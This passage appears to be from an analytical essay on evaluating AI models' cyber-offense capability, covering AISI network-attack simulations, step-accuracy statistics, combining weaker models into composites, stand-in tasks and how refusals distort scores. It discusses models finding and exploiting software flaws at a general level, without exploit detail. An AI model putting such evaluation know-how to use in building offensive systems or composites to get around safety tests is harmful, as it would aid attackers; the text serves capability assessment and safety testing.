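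With only ten attempts each, two equally good systems would show a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes more than a third of the time. The later version's improvement is more convincing because it also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulation that no model had finished before.

Under the p^L formula, success on 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts corresponds to a step accuracy of 96.3%, and 6 of 10 to 98.4%. But the formula fits these runs poorly. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026), which draws on AISI's paper, reports that Opus 4.6 completed between 11 and 22 steps per run, averaging 15.6. If every step were equally likely to end a run, over 40% of runs with that average would stop before completing 11 steps, and the chance that ten runs would all get that far is about 0.4%.

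The runs may have got stuck at the same few hard steps, or they may have run out of tokens at a similar stage. If copies of Opus 4.6 get stuck in the same place, adding more copies will help very little, and the composite will need a different component for those steps. If they run out of tokens, a larger budget or better handoffs could take them further. AISI found that models kept making progress up to its limit of 100 million tokens, which supports the token explanation but doesn't rule out that the runs got stuck at the same steps.

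AISI's figures also give a rough idea of what repetition alone can do. Opus 4.6's best run reached 22 steps, which is Mythos Preview's average. Keeping the best of ten Opus 4.6 runs would therefore match a typical Mythos Preview run on steps completed, using roughly ten times the tokens, but would still not finish the task. With no successes in ten attempts, Opus 4.6's true completion rate could be anywhere from practically zero to 26%.

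All of these runs used single models. No run of this simulation with combined weaker models appears to have been published, so the most important cell of the grid is empty. AISI could fill it by using its closed simulation to test a composite against its components and the strongest model at several budgets. That test would still not settle what happens outside the simulation, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

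### From harmless tasks to hazardous ones

Researchers who can't safely test a hazardous capability have to test a harmless one instead, such as repairing software or reconciling ledgers. The results may carry over to finding software flaws. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security work, and that its skill at finding flaws came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, a model that is better at ordinary programming should usually be better at finding flaws too.

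AISI's measurements are consistent with this. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of security task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on ordinary software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the security trend. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, so AISI can't measure exactly how far above the trend they are.

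But two abilities can grow at the same rate from very different starting points. If a model's horizon is eight hours for ordinary software and one hour for security work, and both double every four months, security work will always be a year behind. Abilities can also grow at different rates within one field. Opus 4.6 was already good at discovering flaws but was bad at exploiting them in the Firefox test, so the first ability was a poor predictor of the second.

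It is even less clear that the benefit of combining models carries over from harmless tasks to hazardous ones. Kim and colleagues found that using teams of models greatly improved performance in financial analysis but greatly reduced it in a crafting game. Since the effect varies so much between harmless tasks, a good result on one of them is weak evidence about a hazardous task with a different structure.

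A stand-in task therefore needs to resemble the hazardous one in the features that affect how well a composite performs, such as how easily the system can check its own work. For the kind of flaw Anthropic concentrated on, a program can confirm a finding by making the software crash, so copies can try thousands of times and discard their failures. All 112 of the flaws that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox using such a check were real. The flaw in wolfSSL, by contrast, was a mistake in the program's logic, and Vidoc's models found the right place but misunderstood the consequences. If checking a result took weeks in a laboratory, a composite that relied on thousands of quick attempts would lose most of its advantage.

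The stand-in task should also penalize failed attempts. A composite that fails at a ledger task can start again, but a failed attempt on a defended network may alert somebody and make the next one harder. Tests without this penalty overestimate composites that depend on retrying. The steps of the stand-in should also depend on one another about as much as those of the real task do.

Refusals can distort the comparison in the other direction. A model may refuse a hazardous request that it could carry out, and Semgrep put refused and empty answers in the same category. Three of DeepSeek R1's eight runs on the isolated FreeBSD function fell into that category. Counting such runs as failures measures a model's tendency to refuse as well as its ability, and that tendency may change with the next version. Research on the misuse of combined models suggests that safety tests should cover whole systems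 as well as single models.

A researcher can test whether results on ordinary programming errors carry over to security flaws. Suppose a composite's 50% horizon for finding ordinary errors is two-thirds of the strong reference's. The researcher predicts the same ratio for security flaws that have since been repaired, then tests both systems on old software versions containing several dozen of these flaws, and on the repaired code to count false alarms. A correct prediction would give some reason to trust ordinary errors as a stand-in when measuring the discovery of security flaws. It would be very little evidence about exploitation, which would need a separate comparison by an organisation that can run one safely.
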